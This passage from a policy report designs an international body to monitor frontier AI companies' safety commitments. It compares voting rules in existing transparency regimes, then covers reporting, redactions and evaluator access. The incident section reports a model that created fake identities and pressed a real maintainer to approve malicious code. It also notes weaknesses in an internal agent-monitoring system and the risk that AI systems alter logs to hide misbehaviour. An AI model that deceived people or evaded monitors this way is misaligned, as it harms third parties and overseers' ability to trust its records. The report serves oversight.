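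A single body would need China and the United States to accept the same questions about their companies and to let someone else judge the answers. Neither currently has much reason to do so. That could change after a serious accident, or if Congress turned the September accord into law. American officials could then require audits of frontier companies and might offer to share the results in exchange for something comparable from China.

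## Who should sit on the steering committee, and how should it decide?

A steering committee for AI commitments should probably give votes to governments and independent members, and let companies speak without voting on findings. It should also be able to criticise a member even if that member objects. The evidence comes from four bodies in which governments work with companies, campaigners or outside experts, unlike the government-only reviews of money laundering and bribery. Each body had to decide who votes and how many members it takes to block a decision.

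### Half governments, half campaigners

Eight governments founded the Open Government Partnership (OGP) in 2011 to make governments more open to their citizens. Each member regularly writes an action plan with local civil society groups. The plan contains specific promises, such as publishing public contracts, but no court can enforce it.

The Open Government Partnership (OGP) splits its steering committee equally between governments and civil society. Media Rights Agenda's *OGP Steering Committee Meets in Berlin* (2020) describes 22 seats, eleven for each. OGP's current list, *Government Steering Committee Members*, has eleven governments and ten civil society members. Members serve three-year terms and can serve at most two in a row. The outgoing, current and incoming chairs from each side lead the committee. Brazil, the United Kingdom and South Africa currently hold the government places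 in this leadership group.

The Independent Reporting Mechanism writes the reviews, not the steering committee. It uses its own researchers, who work under a panel of outside experts. Governments can comment on the draft review of their own plan, but the steering committee cannot rewrite the findings.

Reviewers rate each promise for ambition and completion. They first judge whether its potential effect, if the government kept it, is unclear, modest or substantial. Later they rate the government's progress as not started, limited, substantial or complete. A government that promises a workshop and holds it would get full marks for completion but probably a low rating for ambition. Most of the AI scorecards have no rating for ambition.

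Seven months after OGP's launch, its committee still had only partly decided what to do about members that stop acting, according to *OGP Still Developing Rules on Member Noncompliance* (2012). Now a government that repeatedly misses its deadlines, or shuts civil society out of the planning, comes before a subcommittee with equal numbers of government and civil society members. The subcommittee can recommend that the full committee declare the country inactive. An inactive country loses its vote in committee elections and may attend events only as an observer. The committee declared Azerbaijan inactive in 2016, after campaigners complained that the government was suppressing independent groups.

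The penalty is mild and matters only to a government that values its membership. The reviewers are also not fully independent, because the committee writes the rules they work under. A task force of three governments and four civil society members is now considering whether to "streamline" OGP's accountability rules and fit them to the "geopolitical realities" of its members. Britain, which currently leads the partnership, sits on the task force. The task force may well improve the rules, but rewriting them may also let governments influence what future reviews look for, even though they can't change the findings.

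### Three groups on one board

The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) gives companies votes too. In countries that join, the government publishes what it receives from oil, gas and mining, and companies publish what they pay, so citizens can compare the two. The initiative's articles of association (EITI, 2023) give the board 21 seats: nine for countries, six for companies, five for civil society and one for the chair. Most of the country seats go to governments that apply the EITI standard at home.

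Board members try to reach consensus first, but the chair may call a vote. A decision then needs 13 votes, including at least a third of the board members from each group and a third of those from the countries applying the standard. With everyone present, the votes in favour must include at least three countries, two companies and two campaigners. This rule protects each group from the other two without giving any single member a veto. Five of the six companies could block a decision that everyone else supported, as could four of the five campaigners, but one or two companies could not.

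The board judges countries through a procedure called validation. A national group of officials, companies and campaigners supplies documents, and EITI's secretariat drafts an assessment against each requirement. The national group can comment on the draft. A committee of board members then makes a recommendation, and the full board decides on a score, any corrective actions and a deadline for them. A country that misses the deadline risks suspension and eventually removal. EITI also has milder responses, such as the "enhanced scrutiny" it recently applied to Tanzania.

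### How a suspension became an exit

Azerbaijan was one of EITI's early successes, and in 2007 its State Oil Fund won a UN award for applying the standard. EITI also requires governments to let civil society take part freely. The board downgraded Azerbaijan from full member to candidate in April 2015 because of the government's crackdown on independent groups, according to Human Rights Watch's *Azerbaijan suspended over rights crackdown* (2017).

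In October 2016 the EITI board gave Azerbaijan four months to make three legal changes, listed in EITI's *Azerbaijan* (2017). The country had to stop requiring civil society groups to confirm their registration every two years, stop requiring them to register their grants with the Ministry of Justice, and stop requiring foreign donors to register each grant with the authorities. Azerbaijan changed some regulations in January, but Human Rights Watch considered the changes superficial. In February the board's Validation Committee recommended suspension.

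The EITI board suspended Azerbaijan on 9 March 2017 at a meeting in Bogotá, where the country's chief representative, Shahmar Movsumov, made a statement. The board also suspended Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Solomon Islands, according to Report's *EITI Board Meeting decides to suspend status of Azerbaijan*. Movsumov called the decision "unfair" the next day and announced that Azerbaijan was leaving EITI, as RFE/RL's *Baku Quits Natural-Resources Group EITI After Suspension* reported.

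The case shows that a board that includes companies and governments can act against an important oil producer. Specific demands with a deadline helped, since the board only had to decide whether three rules had changed. But the suspension did not make Azerbaijan comply, and EITI lost whatever influence it had there.

Azerbaijan also seems to have lost little by leaving. According to Eurasianet's *Azerbaijan, Dropping Out of Transparency Initiative, Issues Challenge to Foreign Investors*, some international lenders had promised to make their support conditional on EITI's guarantees, so the exit forced them to choose between that promise and important energy projects. Later that year the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development approved a large loan for a pipeline to carry Azerbaijani gas west.

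An AI company could leave just as easily. A committee could reduce the benefit of leaving by continuing to review former members using public evidence. A company that signed at Seoul made its promise to the public, and resigning from a monitoring body would not cancel that promise.

### When one objection is enough

The Kimberley Process began in 2003 to keep conflict diamonds, which rebels sell to pay for wars, out of legal trade. Its members certify their rough diamonds and trade them only with one another. It has 60 participants representing 86 countries, with the European Union and its member states counting as one, according to IANS's *India concludes Kimberley Process Plenary with focus on confidence, compliance and credibility* (2026). The diamond industry and campaign groups take part as observers, but governments make the decisions.

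Participants in the Kimberley Process decide by consensus. If they can't reach it, the *Kimberley Process Certification Scheme* (2008) provides only that "the Chair is to conduct consultations". According to *Paddles for Kimberley* (Smillie, 2010), a draft from August 2001 would have allowed a majority vote when consensus failed. Negotiators could not agree on a voting procedure and dropped the idea. They also never defined consensus, and some governments took it to mean that everyone had to agree.

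The Kimberley Process still managed to act in its first years, when it dealt with missing laws and impossible export figures, which are fairly easy to agree on. In 2003 a committee of seven governments, two campaign groups and the industry's council checked every member's laws, and nine countries lost their places. In 2004 reviewers found that the Republic of Congo was exporting far more diamonds than its own mines and imports could explain. The chair removed it from the list two months later.

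Venezuela was a harder case. It stopped issuing certificates in mid-2005, but its diamonds continued to leave the country. A Kimberley Process team did not visit until October 2008. The next month Venezuela announced that it would suspend itself and halt the trade, and the other members accepted this. Smillie writes that mining and exporting continued.

The worst dispute was over Zimbabwe. Its army seized the Marange diamond fields in 2008 and killed around 200 miners, according to Global Witness, a campaign group. Members argued for months before sending a review mission. In June 2011 the chair, Mathieu Yamba, approved exports from Zimbabwe without all members' consent, and the civil society delegation walked out, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Politics, Principles and Practice* (2011). So the rule requiring everyone's agreement did not even protect the members who objected,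 because the chair decided when members deadlocked.

Global Witness left that December. It had exposed the trade in conflict diamonds in 1998 and helped to create the Kimberley Process, but it now called the scheme "an accomplice to diamond laundering". It cited the failures over Venezuela, Zimbabwe and Côte d'Ivoire, and the recent decision to let two companies export from Marange. Campaigners without a vote can put pressure on governments by threatening to leave, but they lose that leverage once they go. The scheme still had the same consensus rule fifteen years later.

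### Would voting have helped?

In November 2025, Kimberley Process members met in Dubai to consider widening the definition of conflict diamonds to cover violence by militias, mercenaries and private military companies. Thirty countries supported the change, including every African country present. The EU, Australia, Canada, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom refused because it left out violence by governments, according to JCK's *Kimberley Process Meeting Ends With “Everybody Frustrated”* (2025). Many attendees thought the EU was mainly concerned about Russia.

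Smillie had proposed in 2010 falling back on a simple majority for most decisions and 75% for the most serious, such as suspending a member. With only the 30 supporters and six opponents voting, the new definition would have won 83% of the vote and passed under either rule.

It is less clear that this would have been a good result. Jaff Bamenjo, who led the campaigners' coalition, told JCK that leaving out abuses by governments would be a "lowering of standards". The losing side might also have left, which would have removed some large diamond markets from the scheme. Smillie accepts that consensus was important when governments were designing the scheme, because it could not work without the main producers and traders.

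But consensus now prevents much more than hasty changes. The Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition's *No remedy for a broken Kimberley Process* (2025) reported vetoes from all sides and predicted that members would also veto any decision to label particular stones as conflict diamonds. The Dubai meeting could not choose a chair for 2026. Israel had already blocked Qatar, and South Africa objected when the United Arab Emirates offered to stay on. India eventually became chair, but its meeting ended on 4 December 2026 without agreement on the definition of conflict diamonds, according to IDEX Online's *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition*.

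### What the office in Botswana changes

The Kimberley Process got a permanent secretariat in 2024, in Gaborone, Botswana. Its staff keep records, run the data website and support the chair and working groups. The Kimberley Process' *KP Secretariat* describes these duties as "strictly administrative", with no policy input or power to decide. Members chose the first executive secretary, former Chinese trade official Bojun Tang, by consensus.

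This should help a scheme that changes its chair so often. Files and contacts no longer have to move from one government to another, and working groups get help from people who know the rules. In Dubai, South Africa suggested that the secretariat run the scheme for a year, though some participants thought this might be against the rules.

The secretariat does much less for monitoring. Smillie had wanted a small secretariat to manage reviews and follow up on them, but governments gave the new office neither job. Its staff can remind a government that its review is overdue, but they can't send a review team. The Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition complained in 2025 that some countries had gone 10 to 15 years without a review visit. In 2026 a working group of members finished six review reports, and members filed 54 annual reports.

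At New Delhi, members of the Kimberley Process again agreed on how to run it but not on its purpose. They agreed on the secretariat's 2027 budget, how to fund it until 2029, what to do when there is no vice-chair, and who the next vice-chair would be.

### One finding, sixteen votes

For the AI summits, Velasco and colleagues propose a steering committee of leading AI states and list sixteen possible members: Australia, Canada, China, the European Union, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. The criteria for membership could include a country's AI capabilities, experts and regulations, and whether it has jurisdiction over leading developers. The committee's main job would be to set the agenda for work on advanced AI.

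Suppose such a committee also had to approve findings that criticize its members. Its staff have drafted one, the member concerned objects, and all sixteen members are present and vote.

| Rule | What the finding needs | What blocks it | Allies the reviewed member needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | No objection from any of the 16 | Any one member | None |
| Consensus minus the member reviewed | No objection from the other 15 | Any one of those 15 | One |
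| Two-thirds | 11 votes out of 16 | Six members | Five |
| Two-thirds, without the member reviewed | 10 votes out of 15 | Six of those 15 | Six |

Two-thirds of sixteen is 10.67, so a finding needs eleven votes. It can still pass with five members opposed, but not with six.

Under consensus minus one, which the OECD's bribery group uses, a single ally of the reviewed member can still block a finding against it. Suppose each of the other fifteen members independently has a 5% chance of objecting. The finding would then pass only 46% of the time (0.95^15 ≈ 0.46). In a body with 60 participants, like the Kimberley Process, it would pass about 5% of the time. Under the two-thirds rule, the committee of sixteen would approve the finding about 99.9% of the time, even if the reviewed member voted against it.

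Allied governments tend to vote together rather than object independently. The EU and five of its member states hold six of the sixteen seats, just enough to block a finding under the two-thirds rule. The twenty companies that signed at Seoul also come from six of the sixteen members: Canada, China, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. If those six governments protected one another's companies, the committee could never criticise any of the twenty.

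Counting the EU and its members as one, as the Kimberley Process does, would not solve this. The committee would shrink to eleven seats, and only four members could block a finding. Because the EU would represent France, members with a Seoul company at home would hold six of the eleven seats.

A better solution is to avoid voting on findings, as OGP does. Independent reviewers would publish their findings after giving the signatory a chance to correct mistakes, and the committee would vote only on what to do next. If governments insisted on some control, the staff could publish each finding unless two-thirds of the committee voted to stop it. A reviewed member would then need ten allies to block a finding instead of five.

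### Who should step aside?

EITI sensibly bars board members from voting on a matter in which they have a direct personal interest, or where other circumstances could reduce confidence in their impartiality. They must declare the interest, and the minutes record it. A board member from a suspended country also loses the seat during the suspension. But the alternate of a member with a conflict may still vote, which weakens the voting bar if both have similar interests.

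A member who works against the organisation's aims elsewhere is harder to deal with. In 2021 American campaigners filed a complaint about an alternate EITI board member who represented Exxon. According to the civil society representatives on the board, public records show that this person attended at least four meetings with the US financial regulator about a new disclosure rule. An oil industry lobby group attended the same meetings and argued against the detailed reporting that EITI's standard requires. The board failed to reach consensus on ending the person's membership.

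This is the campaigners' account, and attending a meeting doesn't prove that someone shared the lobbyists' position. But the campaigners also cited an assessment by EITI's own secretariat, which found that 30% of the companies supporting EITI neither disclosed certain payments nor explained why. The board had not published the results for each company. EITI has since worked on this weakness, and DiXi Group's *Olena Pavlenko re-elected to the Board of the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative* reports that a board committee finalised a system for evaluating companies between 2023 and 2026.

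The problem would be worse in AI. EITI's board mostly judges countries, whereas an AI committee would often judge companies, and there are only about twenty of them. If OpenAI had a vote, it would regularly judge itself or a competitor. It could gain from criticism of Anthropic, or go easy on Anthropic in the hope of similar treatment later. A strict conflict-of-interest rule would make companies step aside from almost every finding about a company, so there is little point in giving them a vote on those findings.

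Velasco and colleagues want the leading companies in the core group, as observers if only countries can be members. They argue that companies bring technical knowledge and will be more willing to carry out what the summits agree if they are included. As observers, companies could correct errors, explain which details are dangerous to publish and help design the questions. The drawback is that they might share less with a body they don't help to control, but they already answer the OECD's questionnaire without a vote on a committee.

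Governments have conflicts of interest too. The American member should step aside from a vote on OpenAI, and the Emirati member from one on the Technology Innovation Institute, which belongs to Abu Dhabi's government. Excluding all six home governments from every decision about companies would be unrealistic, since China and the United States would be unlikely to join on those terms. Independent members need similar rules. A charity that depends on donations from the founders of an AI company should disclose this, and its representative should not vote on that company. No alternate should vote in place of a member who has stepped aside.

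### Experts with too little influence

Outsiders can have seats on a committee and still be ignored. Canada and France proposed the Global Partnership on AI in 2018, and it began work in 2020. Its steering committee included governments and non-government members. Expert groups ran projects on subjects such as responsible AI and the future of work, with support from centres in Montreal and Paris, and later Tokyo. The OECD provided the secretariat.

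Velasco and colleagues warn that a steering committee can be ineffective if its non-government members are "merely token participants". An AI committee could guard against this by giving independent members votes and requiring governments to explain in writing why they reject a reviewer's advice.

In July 2024 the governments merged the partnership with the OECD's work on AI, keeping the partnership's name and giving all members equal status. The two had the same secretariat and many of the same members, so governments often sent the same officials to separate meetings on similar subjects. This overlap supports placing a new AI committee at the OECD, but a merger that reduces the number of meetings could also leave independent members with less influence.

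### Countries without frontier companies

Velasco and colleagues suggest sixteen members. Ten of them are not home to any company that signed at Seoul, or nine if the EU counts as home to Mistral AI. But none of the sixteen is in Africa or Latin America. Countries outside this core group would join a second track on using AI in the public interest, and the core group would help choose them. This is a reasonable way to keep negotiations about advanced AI small, but it works less well for monitoring, because people everywhere use these models and a dangerous one could harm countries that had no part in building it.

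Governments with no AI company to protect also make useful judges, because they have less reason to fear that a decision will later be used against their own developer. Bahrain, Kenya and Sierra Leone are plausible candidates, since they already take part in international work on AI safety. Some would need help with the technical evidence, and a small country might hesitate to vote against a government that gives it aid or buys its exports. Electing members by region for fixed terms, as the Open Government Partnership (OGP) does, would at least stop the largest powers from choosing which small countries take part.

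The host rules in the Oxford plan have a similar problem. Only core group members could bid to host a summit, and they would choose the winner two years ahead. That rule would have excluded Switzerland, the neutral 2027 host, because it is not one of the group's sixteen members. A troika of India, Switzerland and the 2028 host could prepare agendas, but it should have no say over findings, because hosts want important governments and companies to attend.

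One workable committee would have ten governments and six independent members, with companies as observers. At least four of the governments would come from countries without frontier AI companies, including one from Africa and one from Latin America. The independent members would be researchers and campaigners with no financial ties to the companies they judge. Blocking publication of a finding would take eleven votes, so even if all ten governments agreed, they would need the support of at least one independent member.

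## What powers would the body need?

A monitoring body would need no new law to list promises, ask signatories about them and publish the answers. To check what a company does in private, it would need the company's consent, or help from a government that can compel the company to cooperate. It could criticise or suspend a member only if governments had agreed in advance that the member could not block the decision.

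The nine powers below run from weakest to strongest.

| Power | Consent or legal basis | Cost to the signatory | Who has it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a register of promises | None, since the promises are public | Almost none | METR, for safety frameworks only |
| Set a reporting template | Agreement among member governments | Staff time | The OECD, for the Hiroshima code |
| Publish reports | The signatory's agreement to submit one | Possible embarrassment | The OECD |
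| Put questions to signatories | None to ask; a promise or a law to oblige an answer | Staff time, and publicity if it stays silent | The UN's torture committee and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), for governments |
| Receive outside evidence and whistleblower reports | None to receive them; national law to protect the people who send them | Less control over what others learn | The OECD's bribery examiners hear from outsiders; no AI body has this task |
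| Commission independent tests | The developer's consent, or national law | Engineers' time, some risk of leaks, perhaps a delayed release | National testing institutes, model by model |
| Issue findings | A mandate that the reviewed member cannot block alone | Reputation | FATF and the Open Government Partnership |
| List or suspend a signatory | Rules that members accept when they join | Lost standing, and possibly lost business | FATF and the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative |
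| Call states together | Governments' advance agreement to attend | Pressure to restrict a model | The UN Security Council; no AI body |

The staff would keep a register of the exact words of each promise, its signatories and any deadline, along with every version of each company's safety framework.

The choice of questions affects how specific the answers are. The OECD asks organisations how they manage risk, which invites a general description. A template for frontier developers could ask for dates and events, such as when most employees began using a model, when outside testers received it, and whether a test result had ever delayed a release. Companies could answer by citing pages in documents they already publish, which would avoid a second long report. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 ran to 186 pages, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for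 cybersecurity readers.

Companies that join the new body should promise to answer its questions by a fixed date, since the Seoul and Paris signatories never promised to reply to questions at all. The secretariat would need no special power to write to companies that stayed outside, and it could publish its letters with any replies.

An international office couldn't order a company to hand over a model, so it would have to rely on contracts or national law. Belfield describes how national rules might develop. Companies would first have to tell their government about a planned frontier training run, and later submit a case that the run was acceptably safe. Eventually a regulator could use independent tests to decide whether to allow a release. A regulator with these powers could share its results with the secretariat, which until then would depend on developers to grant access voluntarily.

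Listing also requires agreement on the criteria for adding and removing names. An AI body could not count on banks to penalise the companies it listed, but if a company stopped answering, the body could withhold something it controls, such as permission to appear under its brand.

### One promise, reviewed from start to finish

In the Government of the Netherlands' copy of the Paris Declaration, developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks and, with several qualifications, to support independent evaluation. A secretariat could turn these commitments into five indicators.

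| Indicator | The least a company could do to pass |
|---|---|
| The company has published what the model can do, including its results on dangerous abilities | Publish ordinary benchmark scores and a sentence on dangerous abilities |
| It has published where the model fails and where its tests are unreliable | Warn that the model makes mistakes |
| The risks it has published match those in its internal records | Run few tests, so that it knows of few risks |
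| A qualified evaluator with no financial tie to the company has tested the model | Give an evaluator a few days with the public version |
| If the evaluator had little or no access, the company has given a reason based on the risk | Reply that its own tests found little risk |

Suppose a developer releases a model in January 2027. In its self-report, due on 1 March, it truthfully states that it published a document about the model on the day of release and that an outside group tested the model.

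The secretariat writes back two weeks later. It asks when employees started using the model, when the evaluator got access, what the evaluator requested and did not receive, and whether the company removed anything from the evaluator's report. The company replies that employees had been using the model since October. The evaluator had five working days before the release and used the version with all its safeguards on. The company refused a request for a version without safeguards and removed two pages from the report.

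In April the secretariat asks the evaluator the same questions. The evaluator confirms the dates and adds that five days was too short to test whether the model could carry out a long cyberattack, and that the two missing pages contained the main reason for doubting the company's own results. The evaluator can say this only if its contract with the company allows it, so the body should not count an evaluation as independent unless the contract lets the evaluator share such information with the secretariat.

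The company then gets three weeks to comment on a draft finding. The secretariat accepts its correction to one date. The company also argues that five days was proportionate because its own tests had found little risk, and that it gives every evaluator the same access.

On 1 June the secretariat publishes its finding. The company has met the first two indicators. The staff can't tell whether it has met the third, because they have not seen the internal records. It has met the fourth, since a qualified evaluator tested the model. On the fifth, the company gave a circular reason by using its own results to justify limiting the outside test that could have shown those results to be wrong. The secretariat asks for a longer evaluation and will return to the question on 1 December or at the next major release, whichever comes first.

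The company has probably still kept its promise. It had to support evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the signatories did not decide who judges that. Support also had to be "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that has always given outsiders five days can keep doing so. The text sets no deadline for disclosure, so the company didn't break its promise by using the model internally for three months before anyone outside heard of it. The signatories mentioned internal use in their promise about shutting models down, but not in the one about disclosure.

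A steering committee could close some of these gaps by agreeing on how to interpret the commitments. It might presume, for example, that outside evaluation is appropriate for any model that needs special safeguards under the company's own framework. A company could still decline the evaluation, but would have to explain why. Because this presumption would add to the text of the commitments, the committee should adopt it openly before the first review and ask the signatories to accept it.

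### What an outsider learned at Anthropic

The third indicator is the hardest to check without inside access. In 2026, METR had unusually good access to Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and saw internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but it had free use of Anthropic's models.

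Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less sure in the private version. It put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up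 of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on the private version. It agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already reached its early warning threshold. The public wording was defensible, but someone who had only that wording would have recorded that Anthropic was below the threshold.

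Most of the METR team later concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

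### What the redactions removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

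The main public measurement of AI progress is a composite of benchmark scores, which METR estimates rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Other ways of analysing the same scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR considered that most of them fitted the data about equally well. The public scores alone therefore can't show whether the pace of progress has barely changed or nearly tripled.

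The cause is even harder to check. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the reasons. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half. If AI makes researchers more productive, their employer has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments, and some of the extra progress then comes from the computing power. Tadepalli uses this model:

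software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

If labour and computing power grow at the same rate, computing power contributes 45% of the growth in progress. METR may have seen good evidence against this explanation, but the public version is inconclusive. Tadepalli's account, if correct, strengthens the case for rules that restrict computing power for research.

METR kept two rights that a monitoring body should also have. It had sole control of its methods and conclusions, and it could tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether a finding depended heavily on the redacted evidence.

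But Anthropic could refuse requests. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models themselves. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member had been discussing a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

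These pressures have not stopped METR from criticising Anthropic. In May 2026, it concluded that the company's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey (METR, 2026). Still, reviews shouldn't depend on an evaluator's willingness to risk its next invitation. Common terms of access for all signatories would help, because a company that shut out a critical reviewer would then be breaking a rule its competitors followed.

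### Why companies want secrecy, and what to do about it

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for withholding information. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster, which is partly a safety argument for anyone who fears a race between developers.

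The security reason for redacting evidence is very strong in some cases, such as a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon. The commercial reason is also valid, but it is harder to accept when the company alone decides what to redact, because a redaction that protects a trade secret can also hide bad news.

Reviewers can be hacked too. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its account for using public models, and that in May others probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes neither group reached anything sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses. A secretariat with confidential files on every leading developer would be a much more attractive target.

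The simplest way to handle secrets is for the secretariat to publish its finding and put the sensitive evidence in a closed annex for approved readers. Choosing those readers is difficult, because if every government on the steering committee could open the annex, a company would be showing its methods to its competitors' home governments. Access should probably be limited to the secretariat's staff and a few cleared reviewers. The committee would receive the finding and a statement of how much the finding relies on the annex.

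Cleared reviewers could also examine evidence where it is already held, without building a large store of secrets elsewhere. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR staff company hardware, a place to work, and nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team has. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reported that the company cannot veto METR's publication of its risk analysis. METR's own rules offer a model for protecting the little information that reviewers take away. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and at the most restricted end only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are studying (METR, 2026).

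The body could answer some questions with much less detail. Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, has proposed an international reporting regime for developers and for the firms that rent out computing power. It could reveal a developer that was splitting a training run between suppliers or countries to avoid regulation. According to the Initiative's *Importance of AI international reporting regimes highlighted at key summits* (2024), Trager would protect customers by reporting only metadata where possible, which might mean the size and date of a computing job but not its content. He accepts that national security may require some exceptions, which could exclude military projects altogether.

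METR has also tried using the same procedure for several companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models in early 2026. Each received a private report and could approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public one, but none had editorial control, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but were not asked to approve it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says METR also offered a "silent exit option", which presumably let a company withdraw without public notice. That may have been necessary to get four competitors to join a pilot. A public monitoring body should not offer it, because companies that expected bad results could leave without the public knowing.

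The most useful change would be to let someone other than the company decide whether a redaction is justified. A company could mark a passage and give its reason, and a small panel of cleared reviewers could decide whether the reason was good enough. If the panel rejected the reason and the company still refused to release the passage, the secretariat would respect the refusal, report it, and treat any claim that depended on the passage as unverified. National authorities can go further. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports a proposal for the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic, a step no voluntary body could take.

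All these arrangements limit the benefits of publishing evidence. Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that when evaluators publish their evidence, other companies can copy methods that work, outside scientists can contribute, and everyone can judge whether the evaluators are any good. A closed annex offers none of these benefits, which is a good reason to decide passage by passage what to keep secret.

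Cotra also objects to the current interest in verification, arguing that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to prove or disprove, so outsiders should concentrate on producing new evidence. This is right about a claim such as "our safeguards are adequate", but less persuasive about promises that are already precise, such as a date for publishing test results. A secretariat that asked narrower questions would also, over time, get claims that someone could check.

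### Can reviews keep up with new models?

Anthropic published a risk report on 14 August. METR's two reviews of it appeared 67 and 83 days later, on 20 October and 5 November, according to *Updates*, METR's dated list of its work. By then METR had also published a summary of its tests of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The public therefore got an outside opinion on Anthropic's July models in November, after their successor had already been tested.

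Reviews can be much faster when they cover less. On 3 March 2026, Anthropic gave METR a version of its report on the sabotage risk from one model, Claude Opus 4.6, and METR published its assessment nine days later (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026).

A yearly review alone would be too slow if developers release new models every quarter. But a secretariat could hardly study every model for eleven weeks. If the nine companies on the Dutch copy of the Paris Declaration each released four major models a year, the secretariat would have 36 to examine. It would do better to review each company fully once a year and require short reports when something important happens between reviews. One possible set of triggers follows.

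| Event | Report due | What the company would report |
|---|---|---|
| Most employees get access to a new frontier model | Within two weeks | Its main test results and the safeguards on internal use |
| The company releases the model | The same day | What has changed, and who tested it from outside |
| A model reaches a danger threshold in the company's framework | Within three days | Which threshold, and what the company has done |
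| The company changes its framework | Before the change takes effect | The old text, the new text and the reason |
| A serious incident occurs or a major safeguard fails | A first notice within one day | What happened, who may be at risk and what the company still doesn't know |

The first trigger matters because developers can use a model for months before releasing it, if they release it at all. METR used the date when most employees received each model to compare unreleased models with public ones. Someone who watches only public launches can miss a model that is already helping to build its successor.

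Event reports could also spare a company unnecessary reviews. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) considers Anthropic's argument that its assessment should cover future models within a specified scope. A secretariat could likewise write each finding to apply to later models until one exceeded a stated limit. Outsiders would need to be able to measure models against that limit, because otherwise the company could decide that every new model was within it.

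More frequent reporting would not reveal problems that a company had missed. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a filter that screens for dangerous content. With an event report, others would have learned of the gap as soon as Anthropic found it. To find it sooner, someone would have had to test whether the filter worked, for example by sending harmless requests that it ought to block.

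### Incidents and whistleblowers

The Paris signatories left open how to classify and report incidents, but they mentioned "other material precursor signals of serious harm", which could cover near-misses.

Requiring companies to report near-misses as well as harm would make a large difference. Bot Mutiny reported that, by Anthropic's account, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute and used them to press a real software maintainer to approve malicious code. The institute investigated and found no evidence of real-world harm, so a company that had to report only harm could have left this incident out. Other developers would still want to know that a model had deceived a stranger outside the test.

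An incident report also needs a follow-up date. METR and the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research found weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its working systems, but METR had not verified this. METR has also warned that AI systems could cover up their own misbehaviour. A secretariat should therefore ask the reporting company how it knows its logs are complete and whether the model under investigation could have altered them.

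Employees can reveal things that an evaluator never thought to request. The governments that signed the Paris declaration promised whistleblowers channels for raising concerns about systemic risks "on reasonable grounds without fear of legal or professional retaliation". A secretariat could receive reports from these channels and use them to ask a company better questions, without naming the source or publishing an allegation it could not support. It could not stop an employer from dismissing or suing a whistleblower, because only national law can do that. The United States, where many frontier developers are based, did not sign the declaration, so an American employee who contacted a secretariat in Oslo might have no protection at home.

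Internal reporting channels matter for the same reason. The Paris developers recognised that it is important to have reporting lines that protect their own researchers. The Future of Life Institute (2025) surveys companies about their whistleblowing policies, and a secretariat could ask every signatory the same questions. It should also ask whether confidentiality agreements prevent staff from talking to evaluators or governments.

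### Calling governments together

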